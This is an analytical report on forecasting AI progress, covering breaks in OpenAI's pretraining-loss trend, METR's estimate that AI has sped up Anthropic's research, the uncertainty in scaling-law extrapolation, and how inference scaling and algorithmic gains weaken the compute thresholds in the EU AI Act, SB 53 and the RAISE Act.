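For excess loss to fall seven times as fast from a given level, the logarithm of g must be seven times as large, so g must be raised to the seventh power. If the effective compute of OpenAI's base models had been growing fifteenfold a year before the break, as in the earlier examples, it would have had to grow about 170-million-fold a year afterward, which is impossible. If it grew fifteenfold a year after the break, it had been growing only about 1.5-fold a year before. Under the same assumption, METR's range of a four to ten times faster fall implies earlier growth of 1.3- to 2-fold a year.

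Growth that nearly stalled and then returned to an ordinary pace could produce the whole break. The calculation assumes one formula throughout, and nobody outside OpenAI knows the company's actual growth rates.

GPT-4.5 is evidence that the early line was unusually flat. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) puts its loss at about 0.876, compared with 0.902 to 0.904 for GPT-4o, o1 and o3. OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a larger model, in early 2025, but GPT-5.2's loss was back near GPT-4's. OpenAI could evidently reach a lower loss a year before the break and chose not to build its next products that way, probably because of cost.

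If "recovery" means that OpenAI has resumed normal growth, the new pace could last. If it means that OpenAI has released a backlog of ideas and unused compute, the pace should drop when the backlog runs out. The total fall since late 2022 averages a little under 0.05 a year over the four years. At that pace, a further fall of 0.08 would take about 20 months.

#### Why capability scores do not show the same break

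A sevenfold change in pretraining progress ought to be visible in what models can do. Yet neither ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a break in early 2026. On Anthropic's version of ECI, GPT-4.5 scored 137 and GPT-4o 127, so a loss 0.026 lower went with ten extra points. If that ratio held, the extra fall of 0.10 since February would have added almost 40 points. (The ratio is crude, because the two models differ in more than their loss.)

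Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich suggest in a METR research note of 5 December, described by Techkoll, that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens. They say OpenAI's models could have improved mainly in this way before 2026, while their pretraining loss hardly changed. Pretraining could then have taken over as the source of the gains, keeping the overall trend straight. Researchers could test this by measuring the models at a fixed, small number of output tokens. If this explanation is right, OpenAI's models should show a much sharper acceleration in 2026 on that measure than on ECI.

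### Has AI accelerated AI research?

The most consequential explanation for the fall in loss is that OpenAI's researchers now work much faster because they use AI. OpenAI's losses alone are not enough to test this, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is directly relevant. METR staff spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen people and studying internal data on benchmarks, compute and staff.

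Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's internal capability index, the AECI, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9. Including every developer's models lowered the estimate from 1.9 to 1.4. METR said this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

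METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, while other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders can check the benchmark trend, but they can check much less of the reasoning about its cause. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of that evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. The 80% figure is therefore an informed judgement by people with unusual access.

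#### How much faster would researchers have to be?

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated how much help researchers would need from AI to double the overall pace of progress. If training compute and better methods each contributed one unit of progress a year, doubling the total from two to four without extra compute growth would require methods to contribute three.

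Finding better methods takes both labour and compute for experiments. In Cotra's simple model the two matter equally, so the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour. Tripling the rate would take nine times as much effective labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra gives a range of four to nine times, and perhaps ten by now, because easy discoveries run out sooner when research moves faster.

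Anthropic's staff report a speed-up of about twelvefold from internal models, which would be enough, but people often misjudge their own productivity. Kwa (2026) estimates the uplift more indirectly in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, a METR note based on Anthropic's report that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. Kwa argues that this implies a more than twofold uplift from coding agents alone, which is compatible with Cotra's range but does not establish it.

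#### A jump, or reasoning models arriving late

Most of the change in Anthropic's scores could also have been a one-off jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models' scores alone could fit a single jump with the arrival of Mythos, Anthropic's largest family of models, and no change in the pace of improvement. The newer internal models in METR's data are evidence against this, because their scores keep rising faster than the old trend.

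There could also have been both a jump and a change in slope. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) refitted METR's chart with a jump at Mythos and a new slope after it. The new slope was 1.63 times the old one, or 1.69 times if the faster pace started ten weeks after the first Mythos model was available. The estimated pace also depends on which models are included. Leaving Mythos out gives a recent pace of about 35 points a year, while the Mythos models improve by 27 to 29 points a year. Those two trend lines would soon cross, so at least one of them has to change.

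nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running series of posts with a recent entry on METR's findings, accepts the change of slope but doubts the cause. OpenAI's progress on ECI roughly doubled its pace in 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company has sped up once, so the industry is not moving at four times its original rate. Perhaps Anthropic just got the benefits of large-scale reinforcement learning a year later.

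This explanation is simple and uses the public data well. It predicts that Anthropic's scores will continue along a straight line at the new pace. If AI is increasingly speeding up research, the line should instead keep bending upwards. METR's unpublished evidence may already count against nostalgebraist's view, but outsiders cannot check.

Even if METR is right about Anthropic, the same effect would probably not explain OpenAI's losses. Doubling OpenAI's old pace would give a fall of 0.044 a year, well short of 0.156. The two measures need not move in proportion, but a sevenfold change seems to require an unusually slow start as well. This fits METR's view that Anthropic's loss has also fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's had kept falling in earlier years. OpenAI's break therefore most likely reflects a recovery in pretraining, with some help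 from AI-accelerated research.

### Data that would separate the explanations

| Explanation | OpenAI's loss over the next year | Other evidence to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Backlog of delayed progress | Falls more slowly once the backlog runs out | Little or no break at companies that never stalled |
| Faster growth in compute | Keeps falling fast only while compute does the same | New models stay on the old curve of loss against compute |
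| AI-accelerated research | Keeps falling fast, perhaps faster | Compute needed for a given loss drops more quickly each year |
| More code in the training data | Falls for as long as the mix improves | Much smaller gains on other kinds of text |

A slower fall in loss would not by itself prove that a backlog had run out, because gains shrink under a power law anyway. If the floor were 0.50, each gain would be 30% smaller at a loss of 0.78 than at 0.90. Forecasters should allow for this before deciding that the pace has changed again.

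The most useful disclosure would be the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which Raschka asks for. If the 2026 models lie on the old curve, OpenAI improved them by using more compute. If they lie below it, better methods or data explain part of the improvement. Faisal reports that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26 FLOP, which hints that better methods or data mattered more than raw compute, at least at Anthropic.

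OpenAI could also publish tokenizer-corrected losses on text other than its own code, along with the date each training run ended. The end dates would help because release dates can bunch together models whose training overlapped, which makes the line look steeper. Mowshowitz wants every frontier company to publish its losses, even if outsiders can compare them only within one company's family of models.

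METR has also listed the kinds of evidence that it saw at Anthropic but could not describe, including intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The estimates of algorithmic progress would help most in identifying the cause, because if AI is speeding up a company's research, the compute needed to reach the same result should fall faster each year.

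## How much uncertainty should a forecast built on a scaling law carry?

A trend break can take most of a year to recognise, so a forecast has to allow for breaks that nobody has noticed yet, as well as for measurement error in the law's fitted constants. These are separate risks, because a law can change even if its constants were estimated accurately. Statistical error bars cover only errors in the constants, and many forecasts lack even those. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) reports that most existing methods produce a single best estimate.

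### When the law holds but the constants are off

Suppose excess loss falls with compute C as K/C^α, and the fit is accurate at the largest run so far. If the estimated exponent is off by δ, the predicted excess loss at r times that run's compute is off by a factor of r^δ. With an error of 0.02 in the exponent, the prediction is off by about 5% at ten times the compute, 15% at a thousand times and 32% at a million times.

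Errors of this size are often tolerable. If the exponent is 0.15, give or take 0.02, halving the excess loss takes between 59 and 207 times as much compute. If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, reaching that level takes between 1.5 and 2 years. But as Zhao and Ren point out, such an error band assumes that the loss floor is known and the power law holds.

An unknown floor makes a forecast less reliable still. The two invented laws below are almost identical over the tested range, which ends at 100 times the compute of the smallest run.

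| Compute | Law A: 1.8 + 1.2/C^0.15 | Law B: 1.5 + 1.5/C^0.1106 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 2.65 | 2.66 |
| 100 (largest run) | 2.40 | 2.40 |
| 10,000 | 2.10 | 2.04 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.95 | 1.83 |

The two laws give fairly similar losses even at the bottom of the table, but they differ widely in the compute needed to reach a given loss. A loss of 1.9 takes about 16 million units of compute under law A and 155,000 under law B, a hundredfold difference. A loss of 1.75 is possible only under law B.

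The same thing happens with real models. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted the standard formula to several separate samples of 128 training runs, using models of 4 to 34 million parameters. The fitted curves were close together near the data but diverged beyond it, because the estimates of the floor varied wildly between samples. Researchers can do many small runs, since 1,024 runs at 34 million parameters take as much compute as one at a billion, but the team concluded that estimates of the floor are unreliable until loss begins to level off.

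The floor can even change which of two designs looks better. Lourie and his co-authors compared two places to put a Transformer's normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside the network in a stable range. When they fitted a separate floor for each design, the older design's projected performance eventually overtook the newer one's, at sizes beyond any they had tested. When both designs shared a floor, the newer one stayed ahead. They favoured the newer design, partly because it did better at the sizes they had tested.

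Error bars also assume that each training run was a fair test of its model size. Small models are very sensitive to settings such as the learning rate. Lourie and colleagues could not recover a reliable law with four or 16 randomly chosen combinations of settings per model size. The law was visible but imprecise with 64, and it accurately predicted larger models with 256. A forecaster who tunes too little can therefore get a tidy curve with narrow error bars around the wrong answer, much as Kaplan's team did in 2020. It is safer to refit the law with several plausible floors and report the whole spread of results.

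### Laws that allow for bends

Some researchers have tried to build changes of slope into the formula. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a curve made of several power laws joined smoothly together. With one break it is

y = a + b·x^(−c₀)·(1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

Here y is the error or loss, x is the input that grows, and a is the floor. The break is at x = d. The last factor is close to 1 when x is well below d, so the curve falls with slope c₀. When x is well above d, that factor is approximately (x/d)^(−c₁), so the slope becomes c₀ + c₁. The constant f sets how gradual the change is. Each further break adds another factor of the same kind.

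With enough breaks, this formula can fit any smooth curve, so the team tested it on held-out data from larger scales. It gave the best extrapolation on 69% of image-classification tasks, compared with 14% for the next best formula, and on 75% of language tasks, compared with 10%. In most of the team's charts, though, the fitted points already covered the region around a break. These results show that the formula can follow a bend that has started to appear, which is easier than predicting one in advance.

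Whether a coming break is visible depends on how sharp it is. Suppose a break adds 0.1 to the slope. At half the compute where it occurs, a gradual break (f = 1) has already lowered excess loss to 4% below the old line, which careful experiments might detect. A sharp one (f = 0.1) has lowered it by only 0.001%. At ten times the compute where the break occurs, both have lowered it by about 21%.

Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, extended the approach to several inputs at once, including parameters, data, training steps and inference steps. They tested it on a small network that had to learn which four of 40 bits determine the answer. The network makes no visible progress for the first few hundred training steps, yet the law predicted the later improvement correctly. Each point was an average of more than 100 training runs, which removed most of the noise.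 Even in a simulation with no noise, the law could predict what lay beyond a break only if the fitted points came close enough to the break.

Companies can't train a frontier model a hundred times to average out the noise. A scaling law also covers only the inputs its users include, so forecasters could not have predicted reasoning models from a curve fitted to pretraining compute. Scaling laws that allow for bends reduce error within a known set of inputs, but forecasters have to estimate the chance of a new input some other way.

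### Benchmark scores are harder to predict than loss

Loss gives some signal at every model size, but a hard benchmark may give none until a model is fairly large. Lourie and colleagues cite earlier work by Lourie in which as few as 39% of benchmark tasks scaled reliably.

Accuracy usually follows an S-shaped curve, and small models sit on its flat lower end. For example, take two models whose compute differs tenfold, with the smaller one scoring 0.5%. An S-curve running from 0% to 100% predicts a score of 8% after three more tenfold increases in compute if the larger model scores 1%, and 58% if it scores 2%. On a test with 100 questions, scores of 1% and 2% differ by one correct answer.

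van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, found a way to get more information from weak models. They made each benchmark easier by degrees, for instance by showing the model the first part of a correct solution, or the full solution with some of the words masked. Models that scored near zero without help improved smoothly as the hints grew. The team then fitted one curve to compute C and hint level H together:

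accuracy = L + (A − L)·σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)

σ is the standard S-shaped function, C is measured on a logarithmic scale, and L and A are the lower and upper limits. (The full version also has a minimum score, to allow for a flat stretch before improvement begins.) Setting H to zero gives the forecast for the original benchmark.

Across several families of models and three benchmarks, hints reduced the median error from 21 percentage points to 4.3. The most detailed test used a third kind of hint, in which a stronger model influences each word that the weaker one writes. From models trained with at most 10^20 FLOP, the team forecast the score of a model trained with 10^23 FLOP on school-level maths problems. The forecast was within three points of the true score of 25.9%. An ordinary fit to the same models gave a forecast 13 points too low, and including models trained with up to 10^22 FLOP only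 reduced the error to 12 points.

Forecasts from ordinary fits can also be far too high. From the two smallest models in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, the usual method predicted that the 32-billion-parameter version would score almost 100% on a maths contest, but it scored 12%. With hints, the forecast from the same two models was off by three points.

These results are impressive, but the method needs good data. When the team used one training run at each compute level instead of averaging several, the mean error in the detailed test rose from 3.3 points to 10.2. The method also needs a benchmark with worked solutions. Only one of the five model families was a true series trained on a single recipe. The method predicts scores for models built the same way as the small ones, so if a developer changes the training data or adds much more reinforcement learning, the forecaster again has to estimate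 the chance that the law itself has changed.

### How often other technologies left their trends

AI's history is too short to show how often its trends break. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) studied the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to beer. For each year in the records, they forecast later costs using only the data available at that point, then measured the errors across more than 6,000 forecasts. Several of the technologies had clear structural breaks. Farmer and Lafond did not model these separately, so the measured errors include their effect.

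Their model treats the logarithm of cost as a random walk with a steady drift. If K is the typical size of a year's random shock, and the forecaster estimates the drift from m yearly changes, the expected squared error after τ years is

K²(τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from accumulated shocks. The second comes from error in the estimated drift, which matters more the further ahead the forecast goes. With five years of data, a ten-year forecast has an expected squared error of 30K². With 16 years of data, it is about 16K², so the typical error is about a quarter smaller. The squared errors in the real data were roughly twice as large as this formula predicts, because good and bad years tended to come in runs.

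The fastest-improving technologies are a useful benchmark for AI. Dividing the size of a typical yearly shock by the yearly rate of improvement gives the error in terms of months of progress. The error is about six or seven months for transistors and hard drives, ten for memory chips and twelve for DNA sequencing. Anyone who claims that a one-year forecast of AI progress is accurate to within a month or two therefore needs a good argument for why AI progress is more regular than progress in these technologies.

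When two forecasting methods give the same date, their agreement provides less support for that date if the methods tend to make the same errors. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based on elapsed time with forecasts based on cumulative production. The two kinds of forecast usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts. AI forecasts based on calendar trends and those based on compute growth probably share errors too, because compute has grown over time.

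*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), the best-known survey of sudden jumps, summarizes work by the research group AI Impacts on 38 technological trends. The group found ten clear cases in which a single event added more than a century of progress at the previous rate, including the first nuclear weapons and the first transatlantic telegraph. That is a rate of about 0.1% a year for each trend. The group chose trends it suspected of being discontinuous, so this rate is at best an upper limit for technology in general.

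But few AI plans depend on whether a century's progress arrives at once. A much smaller change can catch a planner out, such as a doubling time that falls from seven months to three and a half. Sharp changes in the rate of progress were also more common in the survey, occurring at least once in 15 of the 38 trends. In 14 of those 15, a change of pace coincided with a jump. Grace warns that this observation was quick and needs checking. If it is right, a forecaster who sees AI capabilities jump should also raise their estimate of the chance that the pace has changed.

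None of these records directly gives a yearly probability for AI. Some of the survey's trends run for centuries, while important AI measures have existed for less than a decade. METR's time horizons go back to models from 2019 and show one clear, lasting change of pace in nearly eight years, or about 13% a year. OpenAI's pretraining losses show one such change in four years, or 25% a year. With only one change in eight years, the true rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 50% a year.

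### Old data or recent data

After a possible break, a forecaster has to decide how much of the old data to keep. *Forecasting under Long Memory and Nonstationarity* (2019), which cites work by the economists Pesaran and Timmermann, describes the trade-off. A longer window of data averages out more noise, but it adapts more slowly and may mix two regimes.

The table below works through an invented case in which a capability measure has five years of data from before a change of pace, and random shocks add or remove about one doubling a year. Errors are in doublings a year. The larger change, 1.6 doublings a year, is the difference between a seven-month and a 3.6-month doubling time.

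| Data since the change | Change of pace | Error using recent data only | Error using all data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 2 years | 1.6 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| 6 months | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| 2 years | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

Six months after a large change, both methods forecast badly. After two years, the recent data is clearly better. When the change is small, the full history still gives better forecasts after two years, although part of it is out of date. In practice, the forecaster doesn't know the size of the change. *High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns* (2024) explains that the date of a recent break may be easy to find, but its size is hard to estimate because so little data comes after it. It adds that there seems to be no fully satisfactory way to choose a window.

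The best window length has varied between real series. For monthly inflation, windows of 10 to 20 years beat both shorter and longer ones. For technology costs, Farmer and Lafond's forecasts were most accurate with the longest window they compared, 16 years, which suggests that most of those trends were fairly stable. For simulated series that contained a break or drifted gradually, using the data to select the window cut forecast errors by at least 28% compared with using the full history (*Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities*, 2026).

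One simple way to choose a window from the data is to keep the long one until its average clearly differs from the short one's. *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) gives an example with 500 observations and a break in the middle. The average of all 500 is halfway between the old level and the new, so it differs from the recent average by half the size of the break. If the square of that difference exceeds a set threshold, the method drops the older half. A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but slows the response to real breaks.

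Forecasters can also protect themselves against sudden shifts by starting from the latest observation instead of the fitted line. This is one version of the robust forecasts that the econometricians Clements and Hendry have long recommended, which return to the right level soon after a shift. If a capability index jumps five points and then resumes its old pace, forecasts from the old line will be five points too low for every later model, while forecasts from the latest score will miss the jump only once. Farmer and Lafond used this method and found it more accurate on average than a fitted trend line, especially over short periods. However, any error in the latest score carries over into the forecast. The method also protects less well against changes of pace than against jumps, because the forecast will start to drift again if the slope has changed.

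*I underestimated AI capabilities again* combined old and recent trends by judgement. When the best measured time horizon was about five hours, the long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Because the pace might have increased, the forecast used a median of 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is close to that median, though it comes from a harder set of tasks.

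### A forecast that includes a break

Going from 27 hours to 167 hours, about one working month, takes 2.6 doublings. That is about 18 months at one doubling every seven months and 9.5 months at one every 3.6 months. Each estimate assumes a constant pace, and neither comes with a probability, though many forecasts would give the two as the range.

A forecast can instead start from the current pace and add a yearly chance that the pace changes. In the example below, the unbroken trend has a median of 9.5 months, with an 80% chance that the true figure is within a factor of 1.25 of that, to allow for error in the fitted pace. Each year there is also some chance of a break, which is equally likely to halve the doubling time to 1.8 months or double it to 7.2 months, close to the old pace. The example ignores any breaks after the first. The second row applies the same assumptions to 2,000 hours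 (about one working year), which is 6.2 doublings away.

| Milestone | No breaks | 20% chance of a break each year | 40% chance of a break each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours | 7.1 to 12.6 months | 6.6 to 14.3 months | 5.9 to 17.0 months |
| 2,000 hours | 16.8 to 29.8 months | 14.0 to 40.5 months | 12.2 to 45.9 months |

Each cell gives a 90% range. A 20% yearly chance of a break widens the range from 5.5 to 7.7 months for the nearer milestone, and from 13 to over 26 months for the further one. The effect is larger for the further milestone because there is more time for a break to occur. The median hardly moves in any of these cases, so a forecaster who publishes only the median hides almost the whole effect.

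The pace of progress could plausibly slow down or speed up. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute spending, but it had not slowed by November 2026. AI systems that speed up AI research could increase the pace. A forecaster with evidence for one direction should give it more weight instead of splitting the probability equally.

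The ranges in the table are probably still too narrow. For technologies with fast-falling costs, one-year forecasts were typically off by about half a year of progress, even for the steadier technologies, and the example allows much less than that for ordinary error. The example also limits how large a break in the trend can be. If the doubling time immediately fell to 0.9 months, the 167-hour milestone would arrive within two and a half months.

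### Is the probability only a guess?

A sceptic can fairly say that somebody made up the 20%, and stating a precise figure can make a hunch look like a measurement. Statistical methods can estimate whether a break has already happened. *Bayesian Indicator-Saturated Regression* (2026), for instance, describes how to calculate the probability that at least one break occurred in a given past period. But detecting past breaks isn't enough to predict how often new ones will come, and AI's record is compatible with almost any rate.

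A forecast with no break term implicitly assumes that the probability of a break is zero, which is hard to defend after the revisions of 2022, 2024 and 2026. Cotra's Bio Anchors forecast had this problem when it treated algorithmic progress as a fixed trend. If the forecaster states a probability, critics can replace it with their own and see how the forecast changes.

Often the decision doesn't depend much on the assumed yearly chance of a break. A safety team that wants to be ready in 95% of cases needs the early end of the range. For the 167-hour milestone, that date moves from 7.1 months to 5.9 as the yearly chance of a break rises from zero to 40%, a difference of about five weeks. The team can plan for six months without agreeing on that chance. It matters more to an investor who needs to know how late the 2,000-hour milestone might arrive, because the late end of that range moves by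 16 months.

Farmer and Lafond's approach would avoid the guess, because errors measured over thousands of past forecasts already include the breaks. That works when there are dozens of comparable series, but AI has only a handful of capability measures. Most of them cover the same few companies' models, and a single innovation can move them all at once.

Forecasters can at least make the guess testable by writing it down and scoring it. If five independent measures each had a 20% yearly chance of a break, forecasters would expect about four breaks in four years, with only a 1% chance of seeing none. Measures that move together provide much less information. If all five always broke at the same time, the chance of four years without a break would be 41%, so a quiet four years would be weak evidence that 20% was too high.

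## What happens to compute thresholds in law when the scaling law shifts?

Lawmakers who write a compute threshold have to choose one number, so they can't allow for the next revision by widening a range, as a forecaster can. The European Union chose 10^25 FLOP, while the US government, California and New York chose 10^26. Extra requirements apply to models trained with more compute than the threshold, or to the companies that train them. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that had advanced the frontier.

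### What a threshold assumes

Lawmakers use training compute as a proxy for which models are most likely to cause serious harm. The proxy works if the most capable models also have the largest training runs. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) explains that this approach suited the years when pretraining grew fast and predictably, because a single threshold could cover a handful of systems and exempt the rest of the industry.

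But capability also depends on algorithms and on the compute used for each task. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an earlier version of Ord's analysis, offers a rule of thumb in which a tenfold increase in inference compute is worth 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. With algorithmic efficiency added, the rule becomes

log₁₀(equivalent compute) = log₁₀ C + log₁₀ A + 0.7 log₁₀ I

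A threshold on training compute alone works as long as all models have similar training efficiency and use similar amounts of inference compute. Suppose a company trains a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, its methods are three times as efficient as those from the reference date, and its customers use ten times the usual inference compute on each task. The model then performs like an older one trained with 7.5 × 10^26 FLOP, although its training compute was half of California's threshold.

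### What the laws count

Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A developer can argue that its model is an exception. The European Commission can also apply these duties to a model below the threshold because of its capabilities, and it can change the threshold through a delegated act, which the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block. The Act set these duties to start in August 2025 and the Commission's power to fine developers to start a year later.

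President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The Commerce Department could revise those figures. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and no federal threshold has replaced it.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations and a frontier developer as anyone who has trained one or started to. The National Law Review explains that the heaviest duties fall on "large" frontier developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. Only the Legislature can change the compute threshold, though the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year. The department's first report is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report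 Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

New York's RAISE Act also uses 10^26, and its requirements are due to start on 1 January 2027. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) credit California's SB 53 with inspiring both laws, so a weakness in California's definition may spread to other states.

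The laws also differ in which compute they count. SB 53 includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (RL) or other material modification, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). A model with 7 × 10^25 FLOP of pretraining and 4 × 10^25 of RL is therefore above the threshold. Counting RL matters more as its share of training grows. The EU Act's recitals, which explain how to read its rules, also list the generation of synthetic data (training text written by another model), which California's list does not mention.

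Counting the compute used to generate synthetic data can decide whether a law applies. Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP. A larger model, with 500 billion active parameters, generated 10 trillion of those tokens. At two operations per active parameter for each token, that took another 10^25 FLOP. The total is 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, so the new model is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 only if the compute used to generate the synthetic data counts.

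### When users supply the extra compute

Ord considers inference at deployment and inference during training separately, because they have different consequences for the law.

Extra inference compute at deployment lets a model trained below the threshold perform like one trained above it. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP uses 10,000 times more inference compute and matches a model trained with 10^27 FLOP. The 0.7 rule gives an equivalent of about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, still well over every threshold in force. The estimates behind the rule range from 0.5 to 1, and at 0.5 the model only just reaches 10^26. Gains also often level off after inference compute has grown a few hundred- or thousandfold, so the example probably describes what a well-trained model could do on favourable tasks, such as maths and programming.

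Capability then depends on the user's budget. If an ordinary answer costs 10 cents, one with 10,000 times the compute costs $1,000. An attacker with a dozen hard questions can afford that, but a company with a million routine ones cannot. The same model could therefore be dangerous when someone spends heavily on a few questions, even if it is unremarkable in general use. Ord's earlier essay points out that existing thresholds regulate dangerous objects, and a threshold that included deployment compute would have to regulate how people use them. Neither SB 53 nor RAISE is designed for that, because both put duties only on developers, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes. A company that runs somebody else's model with an enormous inference budget has no duties under either law.

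#### Open weights, theft and oversight

If most of a model's performance comes from inference, its weights (the trained parameters needed to run it) are worth less on their own. A thief who wants to run a commercial service would still have to pay for the computing, which would be most of the cost. For the same reason, openly published weights would be less useful to ordinary users, and Ord expects them to spread dangerous capabilities less widely.

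The exception is someone who needs only a few answers, for example about biological weapons. Inference scaling gives that person more models that are good enough, including older and smaller ones that no law covers. A developer can limit how much compute customers use on its own servers, but not how much people use after downloading the weights. Ord's conclusion that securing weights matters "somewhat" less therefore holds better for economic competition than for terrorism.

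Inference is also easier than training to spread across many data centres, so governments would find it harder to track frontier AI by watching the largest sites, and export controls and customer checks would be less effective. According to the earlier essay, a government hoping to gain influence over companies by approving power plants quickly would have less to offer.

Ord saw one safety benefit in models that need more compute per task. If a new model needs 100 times as much, its developer can run only 1% as many copies on the same chips. The first systems to match human workers might cost more than the workers, which would give governments time to study them before they spread. So far there is little sign of that delay. In Redwood Research's analysis of METR's data, successful AI work cost about 3% as much as human labour.

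In February 2025 Ord warned that inference scaling could "derail" governance by training compute, but in the second version of the analysis, in October, he concluded that it complicates the approach. He argued that models with large training runs benefit from inference scaling too, so the most capable models will probably still be among those with the most training compute. That is a good reason to expect training compute to remain useful for ranking models by capability. A fixed threshold could still become outdated, because inference scaling can make every model more capable while the threshold stays the same.

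### When the extra compute stays inside the company

A developer can also use inference to improve its next model. The simplest way is to have a reasoning model write many proofs and programs, check them automatically, and add those that pass to the pretraining data. Ordinary pretraining could then resume its growth, and the thresholds would work much as before.

Ord is more concerned about repeating the process. A developer gives a model extra time to think, trains a new model to produce the same answers without the extra time, and then starts again from the new model. DeepMind used this method for the board game Go. Its AlphaGo Zero program played 25,000 games against itself, using a search algorithm to explore possible moves, and DeepMind trained the network to predict the search's choices. After 72 hours of repeating this, the program won 100 games to none against the version that had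 defeated the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days, its network could play at a professional level without search.

Most of what people want from language models is harder to score than a game of Go, which has a clear winner. As of October 2025, Ord had not seen any company make the method work for language models, and thought its gains might level off quickly. If the method does work, a company could improve its best model many times between public releases.

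The EU counts the compute used in this process, but Ord reads the Act as requiring oversight only when a developer places a model on the EU market. California's SB 53 covers part of the gap by requiring large frontier developers to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but only for models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

Companies keep stronger models than the ones they release. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Anthropic's latest figures, lists three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The newest scored 186.3 on Anthropic's capability index, compared with 179.4 for the company's best public model, Fable 5.2. Outsiders know this because Anthropic chose to publish it. Ord recommends requiring companies to disclose what their current systems can do and how they plan to improve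 them.

### The Claude models below 10^26

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said on 4 December 2026 that people generally overestimate how much compute the company uses. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026), he said that most Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP, some far less, and credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms. The total includes RL and other post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

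At least one earlier leading model also fell below the threshold. In a note quoted by Willison (2025), the writer Ethan Mollick reported hearing from Anthropic that Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Anthropic expected future models to be much bigger, but most of its 2026 models evidently still stayed under the threshold.

McCandlish did not give a figure for each model, and "most" allows for exceptions. A commenter replying to backslashN guessed that the Mythos and Fable models, Anthropic's largest, used more than 10^26 operations, and that Opus 5.5 probably did too. If any of them did, Anthropic is a frontier developer under SB 53. The table shows what the law would then require for a Claude model below the threshold.

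| Duty under SB 53 | What triggers it | Does it cover a model below 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Being a large frontier developer | Anthropic needs a framework, but it has to cover only frontier models |
| Publish a transparency report at release | Each new or substantially modified frontier model | No |
| Send the state summaries of internal-use risks | Internal use of frontier models | No |
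| Report critical safety incidents | Incidents involving frontier models | Probably not |
| Protect whistleblowers | Being a frontier developer | Staff keep their protection, but mainly for warnings about frontier models |

Most of the duties that directly concern the model therefore don't apply. Anthropic may still publish a safety report for it, but could stop without breaking this law. In the EU, the full set of duties would apply if training the model took more than 10^25 FLOP. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether "far less" than 10^26 FLOP means that some models also fall below the EU threshold.

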